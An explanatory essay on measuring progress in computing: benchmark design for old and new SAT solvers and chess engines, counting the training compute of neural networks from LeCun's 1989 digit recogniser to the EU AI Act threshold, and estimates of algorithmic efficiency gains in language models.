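The new solvers still compiled for 32-bit processors, so the main changes were to the old computer's software and the test conditions. Fichte and colleagues installed Debian 10, a 2019 version of Linux that supports processors as old as the Pentium II. The operating system and solvers needed at least a gigabyte of memory, but the Pentium II's cache controller allowed only 512 megabytes, so they chose a Pentium III. They considered it fair to give the new solvers the advantages of a modern operating system and compiler, but the results combine the effects of these advantages with those of better algorithms.

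They also had to choose problems that an old computer could handle. Some recent competition problems were too large to transfer to the Pentium III and run there. Early collections were too easy, since Glucose solved almost every problem in one of them in under a second. They used a set that other researchers had sampled from the 2009 and 2012 competitions to cover a range of difficulty.

Both machines were limited to 512 megabytes of memory, because Intel computers around 2002 rarely had more. This kept the new machine from using most of its 128 gigabytes, although doubling the limit made very little difference to the solvers that were checked. The experiment used only single-core solvers, so the new machine's other cores did not help either. It therefore measures the gain from a faster core and its memory system, which is less than the whole improvement in hardware.

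The old solvers caused more trouble than the new ones. The source code of siege seems to be lost, so only a compiled file was available. Some other old solvers crashed or solved fewer problems when compiled for 64-bit systems, so Fichte and colleagues compiled them for 32 bits. Several also gave wrong answers. The team excluded zChaff, a well-known solver from 2001, for nine wrong answers and another solver for 17, but kept Jerusat, which gave only one.

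*The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) calls the original version of the experiment "bogus" because it did not check answers. In one case, zChaff returned "satisfiable" for an unsatisfiable problem in less than 0.1 seconds. The paper reports nine conflicting answers from the old solvers on new hardware, and argues that correcting for these would make the new solvers look much better.

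The result in the corrected version moved in the opposite direction because the set of solvers also changed. Forklift and Jerusat replaced zChaff and Grasp, and the old solvers' average on the new machine rose from 80 to 91. The new solvers' lead shrank from about 14 problems to 2. With only three solvers on each side, the choice of solvers can affect the result more than the wrong answers do.

### A museum on one modern machine

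Biere and colleagues collect historic solvers, repair them and run them on the same modern computers, so they don't need old hardware. Competition results from different years can't replace these runs, because organizers change the problems, machines and resource limits. SAT Competition (2025), for example, moved to a new computing service and changed its resource limits.

The museum's computers have 2.1 GHz Xeon processors from 2016. Each solver gets 5,000 seconds per problem and up to 127 gigabytes of memory. *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) reports that repairing the solvers took 9,758 lines of patches. Some solvers silently cut off clauses longer than a fixed limit, which changed the problem. Others failed on 64-bit systems. Boehm1, the winner of a 1992 competition, could not read problems with more than 1,000 variables. After the repairs,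 no two solvers contradicted each other on the six sets of problems in the original study.

*SAT Heritage* (2020), by Audemard, Paulevé and Simon, instead preserves old solvers by packaging each one in a Docker container, which holds a program together with the system files it needs. People can then run a solver in something like its original software environment, but at the speed of their own computer. The project does not repair the solvers, so Biere and colleagues expect many wrong answers from the older ones and consider a performance comparison based on them meaningless.

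The museum runs every solver on the same hardware, so it isolates differences between programs far better than the Time Leap Challenge does, and it covers many more solvers and problems. But it cannot show how much hardware improvements helped, or whether a new solver would have worked well on an old computer. MapleSat19, for example, does well on modern machines but poorly on a Pentium III. The repairs also make some old solvers better than the versions people actually used.

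The Time Leap Challenge shows how programs and machines affect each other, but not which part of a machine is responsible for the difference in results. A better result on the Xeon could come from its clock, caches, memory or instructions. Separating these effects would require a simulation or more machines that differ in only one respect.

### How the choice of problems favours an era

The museum's results show how much a comparison depends on which problems are used. The table compares the 2004 version of zChaff with Kissat, which won the 2020 competition. The results come from *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* and *30 Years of Faster and Faster SAT Solving* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2024).

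| Year of the problems | Number of problems | Solved by zChaff (2004) | Solved by Kissat (2020) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 324 | 113 | 264 | 2.3 |
| 2011 | 300 | 108 | 242 | 2.2 |
| 2019 | 400 | 28 | 258 | 9.2 |
| 2022 | 400 | 32 | 276 | 8.6 |
| 2023 | 400 | 57 | 220 | 3.9 |

Kissat wins every time, but its advantage varies by a factor of four. Organizers want problems that challenge current solvers, and older solvers often have no chance of solving these. Old problems have the opposite bias. They understate a modern solver's advantage because it solves nearly all the ones that can be solved. The Time Leap Challenge reasonably compromised by using problems that date from about halfway between its two groups of solvers. With problems from 2022, the old solvers would probably have lost heavily even on the new machine, and the old machine might not have been able to run many of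 those problems at all.

A set of problems can favour particular methods as well as particular periods. The winner of the 2023 competition solved 285 of that year's problems, while the 2022 winner solved 232. On the 2022 problems, the 2022 winner solved 281 and the 2023 winner solved 272. Competitors contribute problems themselves, and Biere and colleagues suspect that many teams in 2023 submitted problems suited to the new techniques they were working on.

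Developers also tune new solvers on problems from past competitions, which gives those solvers an advantage on them. Biere and colleagues respond that old and new solvers rank in much the same order on every set, including problems that appeared after a solver was finished. They acknowledge an interest in the outcome, since they build solvers and help organize the competition. A version of Kissat, from Biere's group, won all three main categories in 2024, according to the University of Freiburg's *SAT Competition 2024 Medals*. The consistent order is good evidence that solvers have improved, but the museum gives no single figure for how much.

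Time limits introduce another bias. Suppose a new solver needs 10 seconds for a problem and an old one would need a million. If the tester stops the old solver at 10,000 seconds and records that time, the new one appears 1,000 times as fast instead of 100,000 times. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes this effect in a comparison of commercial programs for integer programming, a kind of optimization. On the same hardware, their measured speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years, but the time limit probably made the improvement look smaller than it was.

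### A phone against a desktop computer

The smartphone match that Regan cites is a small chess test on physical hardware. In *Komodo 8*, Silver (2014) says he set it up after hearing two strong players claim that engines had improved in the previous ten years only because computers were faster. Komodo 8, then the top engine on CCRL's list, ran on a 2013 LG phone. Its opponent, Deep Shredder 10, was released eight years earlier, in 2006, and ran on a quad-core i7 desktop.

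Silver measured the speed ratio by timing Komodo on both machines as it searched the starting position to a depth of 20 plies. The phone took about 50 times as long. He then ran six games between the engines, with each playing both sides of three openings. Each engine had 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. He had to enter every move on the phone by hand. Komodo won four games and drew two, a score of 5–1.

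That score corresponds to a lead of 280 Elo points, but with six games the true lead could easily be as small as 100. An estimate from ratings gives a similar range. At equal speed, Komodo was rated roughly 460 points above Shredder. Its hardware was 50 times slower, which is 5.6 doublings. One reader of the article suggested that each doubling is worth 50 to 60 points, so the slower hardware should have lowered Komodo's rating by about 280 to 340 points, leaving a lead of 120 to 180. The match is too short to test this prediction closely, but it is strong evidence against the players' claim, because Komodo should have lost badly if engines had not improved.

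Readers disputed the factor of 50. One said that most benchmarks showed desktop processors to be only 8 to 10 times as fast as phones. Another had timed a chess engine on a different phone and desktop and found a factor of 41. The chess timing is the relevant one because the speed ratio varies by program. But Silver timed only Komodo, so the factor of 50 measures how much the phone slowed Komodo. Shredder may have made less use of the new processor and so gained less from the desktop.

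### When a substitute is good enough

A reader of Silver's article suggested running both engines on one computer and giving Komodo a fiftieth of the time, which would have been 18 seconds per game plus 0.2 seconds per move. Software could then have played thousands of games. This would have cut the margin of error by far more than any realistic mistake in the speed ratio would have added. The main advantage of running Komodo on the phone is that the results automatically reflect differences in memory and instructions.

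Rescaled time is a good substitute if the tester has timed the same program on both machines and kept its memory use within the old machine's limit. A short timing run can still mislead if the program's data fit in the cache during that run but outgrow it in a longer one.

Programs that make decisions based on elapsed time need extra care. One SAT solver from 2016 changes how it chooses variables after 2,500 seconds, and then quickly solves many more of the 2002 problems. On a machine a tenth as fast, it would switch after a tenth as much work, even if the tester allowed ten times as long. Old programs can also fail when they run for much longer than their authors expected. Princeton University's release notes for zChaff record an October 2003 fix for a fault that appeared after 2,147 seconds, which is when a signed 32-bit counter of microseconds overflows.

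Emulation helps when the old program cannot run on a modern computer. An emulator is a program that carries out another processor's instructions, so it can reproduce an old program's output and count its instructions. The emulator's running time is a poor guide to the old machine's speed. For a simple processor such as the 6502, which has no cache, an emulator can also count clock cycles accurately, because each instruction's cycle count is known. That would be enough to test a new chess program within the limits of the Mephisto Nigel Short. A Pentium III is much harder to time, because the cycles an instruction takes depend on what is in the cache and what else the processor is doing.

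Running a program on the old machine is most useful when its behaviour there is hard to predict, as with MapleSat19, and the test is short enough to finish. At 900 seconds per problem, a solver needs at most 50 hours for 200 problems. A thousand chess games at three minutes per move, played one at a time with 40 moves by each side, would take about 167 days. Chess testers can instead time an engine on the old machine for a few minutes, as the contributors who ran Stockfish on a 386 did, and then play the games on a modern computer with the same number of nodes per move.

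## Counting the arithmetic used to train old neural networks

Nobody has to run an old neural network again to find out how much computation its training took. Chess engines and SAT solvers choose each step according to what they have found so far, so the length of a search is hard to predict. Training a neural network usually repeats the same calculation for every example, whatever the example contains. A description of the network and its data is therefore enough to calculate the number of operations, in FLOP:

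training compute = 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* derives this formula and lists the cases in which it needs correcting.

### Where the 2 and the 3 come from

A neural network consists of units in layers. Each connection has a weight and carries a number from a unit in one layer to a unit in the next. The receiving unit multiplies each incoming number by the connection's weight and adds up the products. That takes one multiplication and one addition per connection, which is why the formula has a factor of 2. The unit then applies a simple function to the total, but only once per unit rather than once per connection, so the formula omits this step.

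Calculating the network's answer in this way, layer by layer, is the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which starts from the error in the answer and works back through the layers to find how each weight should change. Suppose a unit receives the numbers 3 and 2 over connections with weights of 0.5 and −1. Its total is 3 × 0.5 + 2 × (−1) = −0.5. Suppose also that the backward pass has reached this unit with an error signal of 0.4, which measures how much the network's error would change if the unit's total changed. The program now does two calculations for each connection:

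- It multiplies the signal by the incoming number to find the effect of the weight. This gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.
- It multiplies the signal by the weight to find the effect of the incoming number. This gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and 0.4 × (−1) = −0.4, which it passes back to the previous layer.

In each of the two calculations in the backward pass, the program usually multiplies once per connection and adds the product to a running total, so each takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The forward pass takes two operations per connection for each example and the backward pass takes about four, for a total of about six.

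The 2-to-1 ratio of backward to forward arithmetic is approximate. The first layer has no earlier layer to pass an error back to, so its backward pass takes only as much arithmetic as its forward pass. Updating the weights also takes some arithmetic, but most modern programs update them once per batch of many examples, so the amount added per example is negligible. If a program updates them after every example, the backward pass of an ordinary layer, including the update, takes about three times as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

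### Connections and parameters in the 1989 digit recogniser

A parameter is a number that training can adjust. In a fully connected layer, every connection has its own weight, so there are as many parameters as connections. A convolutional layer uses the same few weights at many places in an image, because a feature such as an edge can appear anywhere. It therefore has far more connections than parameters, and each connection needs its own arithmetic even when it shares a weight.

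*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes an early neural network that read handwritten digits from American envelopes. Its input was a grey image of 16 × 16 pixels. The first layer had 12 feature maps, each a grid of 8 × 8 units. Every unit was connected to a patch of 5 × 5 pixels and had a bias, a constant added to its total. The 64 units in a map shared 25 weights but had separate biases. The layer therefore had 768 × 26 = 19,968 connections, but only 12 × 25 + 768 = 1,068 parameters.

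| Layer | Units | Connections | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, convolutional | 768 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| Second, convolutional | 192 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Third, fully connected | 30 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output, one unit per digit | 10 | 310 | 310 |
| Total | 1,000 | 64,660 | 9,760 |

LeCun and colleagues trained the network on 7,291 digits and went through them 23 times, so it processed 167,693 examples. The count is:

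2 × 64,660 × 3 × 7,291 × 23 = 6.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

Using parameters instead of connections would give 9.8 × 10⁹, which is too low by a factor of 6.6.

Correcting the ratio for each layer lowers the total by about 7%, to 6.0 × 10¹⁰ operations. The first layer needs four operations per connection instead of six. The two fully connected layers need eight, because LeCun and colleagues updated the weights after every example. The second layer still needs about six, because each of its shared weights serves 16 connections, so updating the weights adds little.

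The training method is a larger source of uncertainty. LeCun and colleagues used a version of Newton's algorithm, which also estimates how quickly the effect of each weight changes. If their program did this for every example, it probably needed something like a second backward pass, which would raise the total to about 1.1 × 10¹¹. If it did this only occasionally, it added little arithmetic.

### Checking a count with a second count

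Errors in layer formulas can be much larger than this. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to its current database of AI models, has a table that gives the operations in a convolutional layer's forward pass as 2H²W²CD/S², where H and W are the height and width of the input, C is the number of input channels, D is the number of feature maps, and S is the step between neighbouring patches. The first layer of the 1989 network has H = W = 16, C = 1, D = 12 and S = 2, so the formula gives 393,216 operations. Counting connections, without the biases, gives 2 × 768 × 25 = 38,400, so the table's formula is about ten times too high for this layer. Epoch AI's earlier guide has the correct formula, 2K²CHWD/S², where K is the width of the patch, and this gives 38,400 with K = 5.

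Both guides also work through the Transformer, the 2017 network design on which later language models build. The example version has 213 million parameters and represents each token, or piece of text, as 1,024 numbers. Epoch AI counts 310 million operations per token for a forward pass. Training used 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens, so the total is 3.1 × 10⁸ × 3 × 7.5 × 10⁹ = 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

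This calculation appears to undercount the inputs to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Each attention layer has 16 parallel parts called heads. Every head takes in all 1,024 numbers, but the calculation counts only 64. Correcting this raises the forward pass to 415 million operations per token and the total to 9.3 × 10¹⁸, a third more than the original. It is quicker to assume one connection per parameter, which works reasonably well here because the network has no convolutional layers. That gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion = 9.6 × 10¹⁸, close enough to the corrected count to show that the original was too low.

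### Checking the count against the Sun workstation

Training the digit recogniser took three days (259,200 seconds) on a Sun-4/260 workstation, so the 6.5 × 10¹⁰ operations ran at about 251,000 per second. *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 1993) lists the same machine at 1.1 million FLOP/s when solving linear equations, with a theoretical peak of 3.3 million. Training therefore ran at 23% of the measured speed and 8% of the peak.

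This is plausible, and a count above 100% of the peak would have revealed a mistake. The formula also leaves out some of the machine's work. After each pass, LeCun and colleagues measured the error on all 7,291 training digits and on 2,007 test digits. If this took a separate forward pass for each digit, it added 2.8 × 10¹⁰ operations, which is more than 40% of the training count. With these included, the workstation would have run at about a third of its measured speed. Their general-purpose simulator probably slowed training too, and "3 days" may be a rounded figure.

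LeCun and colleagues also ran the finished network on a signal-processing chip that could do 12.5 million multiply-and-add steps a second. It classified more than 30 prepared digits a second, which takes about 1.9 million steps a second, or 16% of the chip's peak. With image capture and resizing included, the whole system classified only 10 to 12 digits a second. Estimating the network's arithmetic from the system's running time would therefore have included a lot of other work.

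### Karpathy's reproduction

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the network and trained it on a MacBook Air laptop with an M1 processor. The 23 passes took about 90 seconds, which was roughly 3,000 times faster than in 1989. The formula gives the same 6.5 × 10¹⁰ operations for both runs, so the laptop performed about 720 million operations per second. The speedup reflects differences in software as well as hardware.

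Karpathy's reproduction was not exact. The original images seem to be lost, so he took digits from MNIST, a larger collection, and shrank them to 16 × 16 pixels. He used a simpler training method and had to guess how some of the layers were connected. His network misread 82 of 2,007 test digits, compared with 102 for the original. Several later training techniques reduced the errors to 32, but this took 80 passes through the training data, which raises the count to 2.3 × 10¹¹ operations. Students can repeat the experiment with the course notebooks in Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023).

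Karpathy also tried an A100, a data-centre GPU that can do about 300 trillion low-precision operations a second. It was slower than the laptop, most likely because the network is tiny and the program handled one digit at a time. He expected a further speed-up of about 100 times if the GPU processed all the digits together. But the program would then update the weights only once per pass, and LeCun and colleagues had found that the network learned much faster when it updated them after every digit. Training on the GPU would therefore probably take more passes, and the extra arithmetic would offset part of the speed-up.

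### Estimating compute from the hardware

When a paper doesn't describe the network well enough to count its operations, the alternative is:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak performance that the training program achieves. Epoch AI's example is ImageGPT, a 2020 network that generates images. According to its developers, training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the equivalent of one V100 GPU running for 2,500 days. A V100 has a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 30%:

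2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The developers reported neither the utilisation nor the number format. At 50% utilisation, the result would be 1.35 × 10²².

Delays in memory and communication, and calculations that don't divide evenly among a chip's circuits, keep utilisation below 100%. Epoch AI measured 30–75% for convolutional networks on single GPUs, and gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs on many chips. Published figures for individual runs range from 25% for the language model GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. In an earlier guide, Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks when no better estimate is available.

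These utilisation values come from modern GPUs and can be badly wrong elsewhere. At 40% utilisation, the Sun's three-day run would give 259,200 seconds × 3.3 million FLOP/s × 0.4 = 3.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, five times the figure from counting operations. The error would be far larger for Karpathy's A100, which took more than 90 seconds. Even with a peak of only 30 trillion FLOP/s and 30% utilisation, the hardware formula would give more than 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, over 10,000 times the count.

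The two methods agree much better for networks that suit their hardware. When Epoch AI applied both to a few models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. It recommends using both where possible, as a check. When there is enough information, it prefers counting, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation.

Counting is especially useful for older research, because papers often leave out details of the hardware. LeCun and colleagues mention a speech network that took 18 days to train on "an Alliant mini-supercomputer". Dongarra lists a peak of 12 million FLOP/s for one processor of an Alliant FX/4 and 24 million for one processor of an FX/80, which could have up to eight processors. Without the model and the number of processors, the peak alone could be anywhere from 12 million to 192 million FLOP/s, a 16-fold range.

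### Systems that don't fit the formula

The Perceptron, a learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt built in the 1950s, used analogue hardware. Its weights were variable resistors adjusted by small motors, and it multiplied by passing current through them, so it performed no separate operations to count. As with Deep Blue's chess chips, a count can only estimate what a digital computer would need to get the same result. The factor of 3 doesn't apply either, because the machine had only one layer of adjustable weights and didn't need to pass errors back through earlier layers. It also changed those weights only after a wrong answer. Two operations per connection are therefore enough for an example it got right, and about four per adjustable connection for one it got wrong.

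Arthur Samuel's checkers program, from the same period, learned by adjusting the weights in a formula for evaluating positions. The formula had few terms, and most of the program's work was generating moves and searching ahead. Counting only the multiplications in the evaluation would miss nearly all of that work. A better estimate would be the number of positions searched during training times the instructions per position. Epoch AI's database reports integer operations for older models that relied on them, so two entries in the same column can be in different units.

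Programs such as AlphaZero produce their own training data by playing games against themselves. Suppose a program runs its network 800 times to choose each move, then trains once on the resulting position. Choosing the move takes 800 forward passes, while the training step takes the equivalent of three. The formula would include only those three and miss more than 99% of the work. A full count requires the number of games, the moves per game and the network evaluations per move.

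Epoch AI counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, which keeps the count simple but ignores that 16-bit operations generally need less circuitry and energy. The number format matters far more in the hardware method, because a GPU's peak speed depends on it. In a sample of GPUs that researchers used in 2018, the average peak was 9.4 trillion FLOP/s for 32-bit numbers and 110 trillion for 16-bit numbers, so choosing the wrong format would change the estimate by a factor of about 12. Epoch AI assumes 32 bits for work from before 2019 unless the paper reports otherwise.

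Finally, a count for the finished network leaves out the experiments that led to it. LeCun and colleagues also tried networks with fewer feature maps and several without shared weights. One of these had 10,690 connections, so 23 passes would have taken 1.1 × 10¹⁰ operations, a sixth of the total for the final run. Epoch AI advises against including these trials, because papers seldom report them and nobody has to repeat them to reproduce the result. Excluding them is reasonable for comparing finished systems, but it makes the count a poor measure of how much computing a research group needed.

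### How Epoch AI's database reports uncertainty

Each entry in Epoch AI's database has one of three confidence labels, which correspond to 90% confidence intervals.

| Label | True value probably within a factor of | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developers reported the details, or only the utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10 | MedBERT, which trained for a week on one V100 in an unreported number format |
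| Speculative | 31 | GPT-4, for which the hardware and training time come from second-hand reports |

For an entry labeled "speculative", the top of the interval is almost 1,000 times the bottom. One label covers the compute, parameter count and dataset size, and is based on whichever is most uncertain. The compute estimate may therefore be more reliable than its label.

For the digit recogniser, a factor of 3 either way gives a range of 2.2 × 10¹⁰ to 2.0 × 10¹¹. This includes the higher estimate for Newton's algorithm, but not the 3.4 × 10¹¹ from the hardware method. A missing utilisation figure matters little for a modern language model, but on a 1980s workstation it can put an estimate outside the narrowest interval.

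Epoch AI's total for a model covers its initial training and that of any existing network it builds on. Epoch AI records later fine-tuning, which adapts a trained network to a narrower purpose, in a separate column. When it knows too little for either method, it can estimate compute from benchmark scores. It warns against using those estimates to study how compute affects scores, since that would be circular.

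### The European Commission's rules

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train can count as posing systemic risk, which brings extra obligations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow developers to estimate this figure by either method. All operations count equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, and developers have to document their assumptions.

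An annex to the guidelines, also by the European Commission (2025), gives examples of both methods. One language model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so the count is 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² = 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. For another, the annex estimates about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP from 370,000 hours on H100 GPUs, a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%.

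A 30% margin leaves little room for guessing utilisation. A developer who assumes 50% utilisation stays within the margin only if the true figure is between 35% and 65%. Assuming 40% would allow for true figures from 28% to 52%, which just covers Epoch AI's typical range.

The shortcut of six operations per parameter and token is also limited because it leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. The annex allows the shortcut for "large" models, defined as those with many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens they take in at once. This excludes almost nothing, since a model with a billion parameters qualifies for any text of up to several billion tokens. The usual version of the rule is much stricter. It compares the length of the text with the model's width, which is the number of values the model uses to represent each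 token.

For deciding whether a model poses systemic risk, the European Commission generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities:

- **Included:** initial training, fine-tuning, and generating training data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count.
- **Not required:** tests of the model, exploratory research, failed experiments with generated data, and the training of a larger model whose outputs the new model learns from. Developers may also leave out auxiliary networks, such as those that score a model's answers during training.

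For other models, the count includes only compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters. For the program that runs its network 800 times for each training position, this narrow definition would include the equivalent of three forward passes per position. The broad definition, which also counts the 800 runs, would include 803, about 268 times as many.

Developers may also leave out recomputation. Some programs save memory by discarding intermediate results of the forward pass and calculating them again during the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the arithmetic by a third, from three units to four. A developer who calculates utilisation from everything the chips did, rather than from the network's design, would include this extra work, and the result could exceed the 30% margin.

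The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

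## Measuring compute by the performance it buys

A FLOP count gives the same credit to an operation that improves a system and to one that a better method would avoid. Effective compute corrects for this difference. It is the amount of compute that a chosen reference method would need to match the system's performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* writes it as a product:

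effective compute = compute used × efficiency gain over the reference method

If a network trained with 10²⁰ FLOP performs as well as the reference method would with 10²¹, the gain is a factor of 10 and the effective compute is 10²¹ FLOP. Christiano's two chess matches measure the same kind of gain, but for the compute used to run a system rather than train it.

### Equal FLOP, unequal effective compute

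Suppose that an old and a new training method produce these scores on the same test:

| Training compute, FLOP | Score, old method | Score, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 30 | 30 |
| 10¹⁵ | 40 | 50 |
| 10¹⁶ | 50 | 70 |
| 10¹⁷ | 60 | 90 |
| 10¹⁸ | 70 | |

Two systems, one built with an old method and one with a new method, each take 10¹⁶ FLOP to train. The old system scores 50 and the new one scores 70. The old method would need 10¹⁸ FLOP to score 70, so the new system's effective compute is 10¹⁸ FLOP, 100 times the compute actually used to train it.

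At a score of 50 the gain is only tenfold, since the new method needs 10¹⁵ FLOP and the old one 10¹⁶. At a score of 30 there is no gain. The gain depends on the score because ten times the compute adds 20 points to the new method's score and only 10 to the old one's.

Effective compute also depends on the reference method. With the new method as the reference, the old system's effective compute is 10¹⁵ FLOP, a tenth of its actual count. The two systems therefore differ by a factor of 100 on one scale and 10 on the other.

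Real models with equal FLOP counts also differ widely in performance. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed the training compute of 809 language models and their scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style test. After adjusting for release date and developer, they found that among models from ten major developers, one at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this spread probably comes from errors in the compute estimates and from models specialized for other tasks.

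### AlexNet's accuracy with less arithmetic

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made an early measurement of this kind for neural networks in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They fixed performance at the level of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in the field. AlexNet had 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

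"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" (2020) reports how many operations AlexNet and a series of later networks, all trained from public code, each needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Each count is the FLOP per image multiplied by the number of images processed.

EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to match its performance, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer passes through the data and half as many operations per pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier network, used 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet but needed an eleventh as many passes, so its total compute was 4.3 times lower.

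The factor of 44 is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes and took 28 more to gain the last 0.3 points. If its developers had stopped at 62, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a factor of 30. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the weight adjustments shrank during training. This often made the later networks look two to four times as efficient, equivalent to 16 to 32 months of progress at the measured rate, without meaningfully affecting their final accuracy.

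The choice of accuracy level mattered less than the choice of task. The compute needed to reach 92.9% accuracy, the level of the 2015 network ResNet-50, halved every 17 months. In machine translation, the compute needed for a fixed quality fell 61-fold in three years.

Entrants in a public contest cut the cost of reaching ResNet-50's accuracy 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60, while the FLOPs required had fallen only 10-fold over four years. The price fell much faster because it also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud computing and fuller use of the hardware.

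Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied a 300,000-fold increase in actual compute by a 25-fold increase in efficiency. They called this estimate more speculative than their other results. It applies an efficiency gain measured at AlexNet's level of performance to systems that used far more compute, which is only safe if the gain does not depend on scale.

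### Fitting a formula to past language models

Retraining a decade of language models would be expensive, so *Algorithmic progress in language models* relies mainly on published results. It covers 231 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. It measures performance by loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next piece of text better.

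The researchers started from a formula in which loss falls as a model's parameters and training data increase. They multiplied the parameters and the training data each by a factor that grows exponentially with the publication date. If the factor for data doubles in a year, a million words count as two million a year later. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by fitting each to some of their observations and testing how well it predicted the rest.

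In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain per year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the range as roughly 2 to 6. Epoch AI has since reported a much wider interval, 1.5 to 64 times a year, based on updated data.

Extrapolating the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total gain of about 22,000 times, but every comparison in the data shows a gain of less than 10,000 times.

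Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that the formula treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given date. If developers with weaker methods compensate by using more data, fitting the formula will underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the date. Experiments that kept the method fixed found an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of data, but the fit to past models gave about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so it could be nine times too high, in which case the halving time would be about six years.

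Whitfill describes the factor of nine as a first estimate, since the two exponents could differ for other reasons. The bias can also go the other way if developers with better methods use more data. In simulations with a true gain of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between data size and quality of method was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured the effect of compute separately. They used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because each generation includes several sizes trained in the same way. On their capability scale, multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 units on average. Leading models improved by 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra compute explained, so the annual gain was:

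e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

This result depends heavily on the choice of reference family. Using LLaMA 2 alone gives 4 times a year and using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20, and their confidence intervals together run from 1 to 50. Added compute seemed to help the LLaMA 3.1 models less, so the same improvement would take more compute.

A simpler method is to find the model that reaches each level of capability with the least training compute, and measure how fast that amount falls over time. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for models from 2023 to 2025 and found that it fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Such estimates often depend on a few models. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply a gain of 5¹², or about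 244 million times, a year.

| Study | Fixed level | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | AlexNet's accuracy | 1.7 | not given |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | loss on old text collections | 2.7 | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | score on a combined scale | 6 | 1–50 |
| MIRI | capability score | | 16–60 |

The studies cover different years, and the last two include some of the training done after a model's initial training. Epoch AI's best guess for all training is a factor of 10 per year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

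A model trained with little compute can also get its performance from one trained with much more, which is the same problem as with endgame tables. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% as much training compute. Counting BERT's own training raises the total to 103%.

The estimate also depends on which developers are included. Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute needed to reach a fairly low MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers, but almost 8,000-fold when they included small ones.

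### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency could have come from. They trained small models and removed improvements one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying their separate gains would have given a factor of 21.7.

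They then trained two kinds of network at a range of sizes. One was the Transformer and the other was the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and carries a memory forward. For each, they fitted the curve:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

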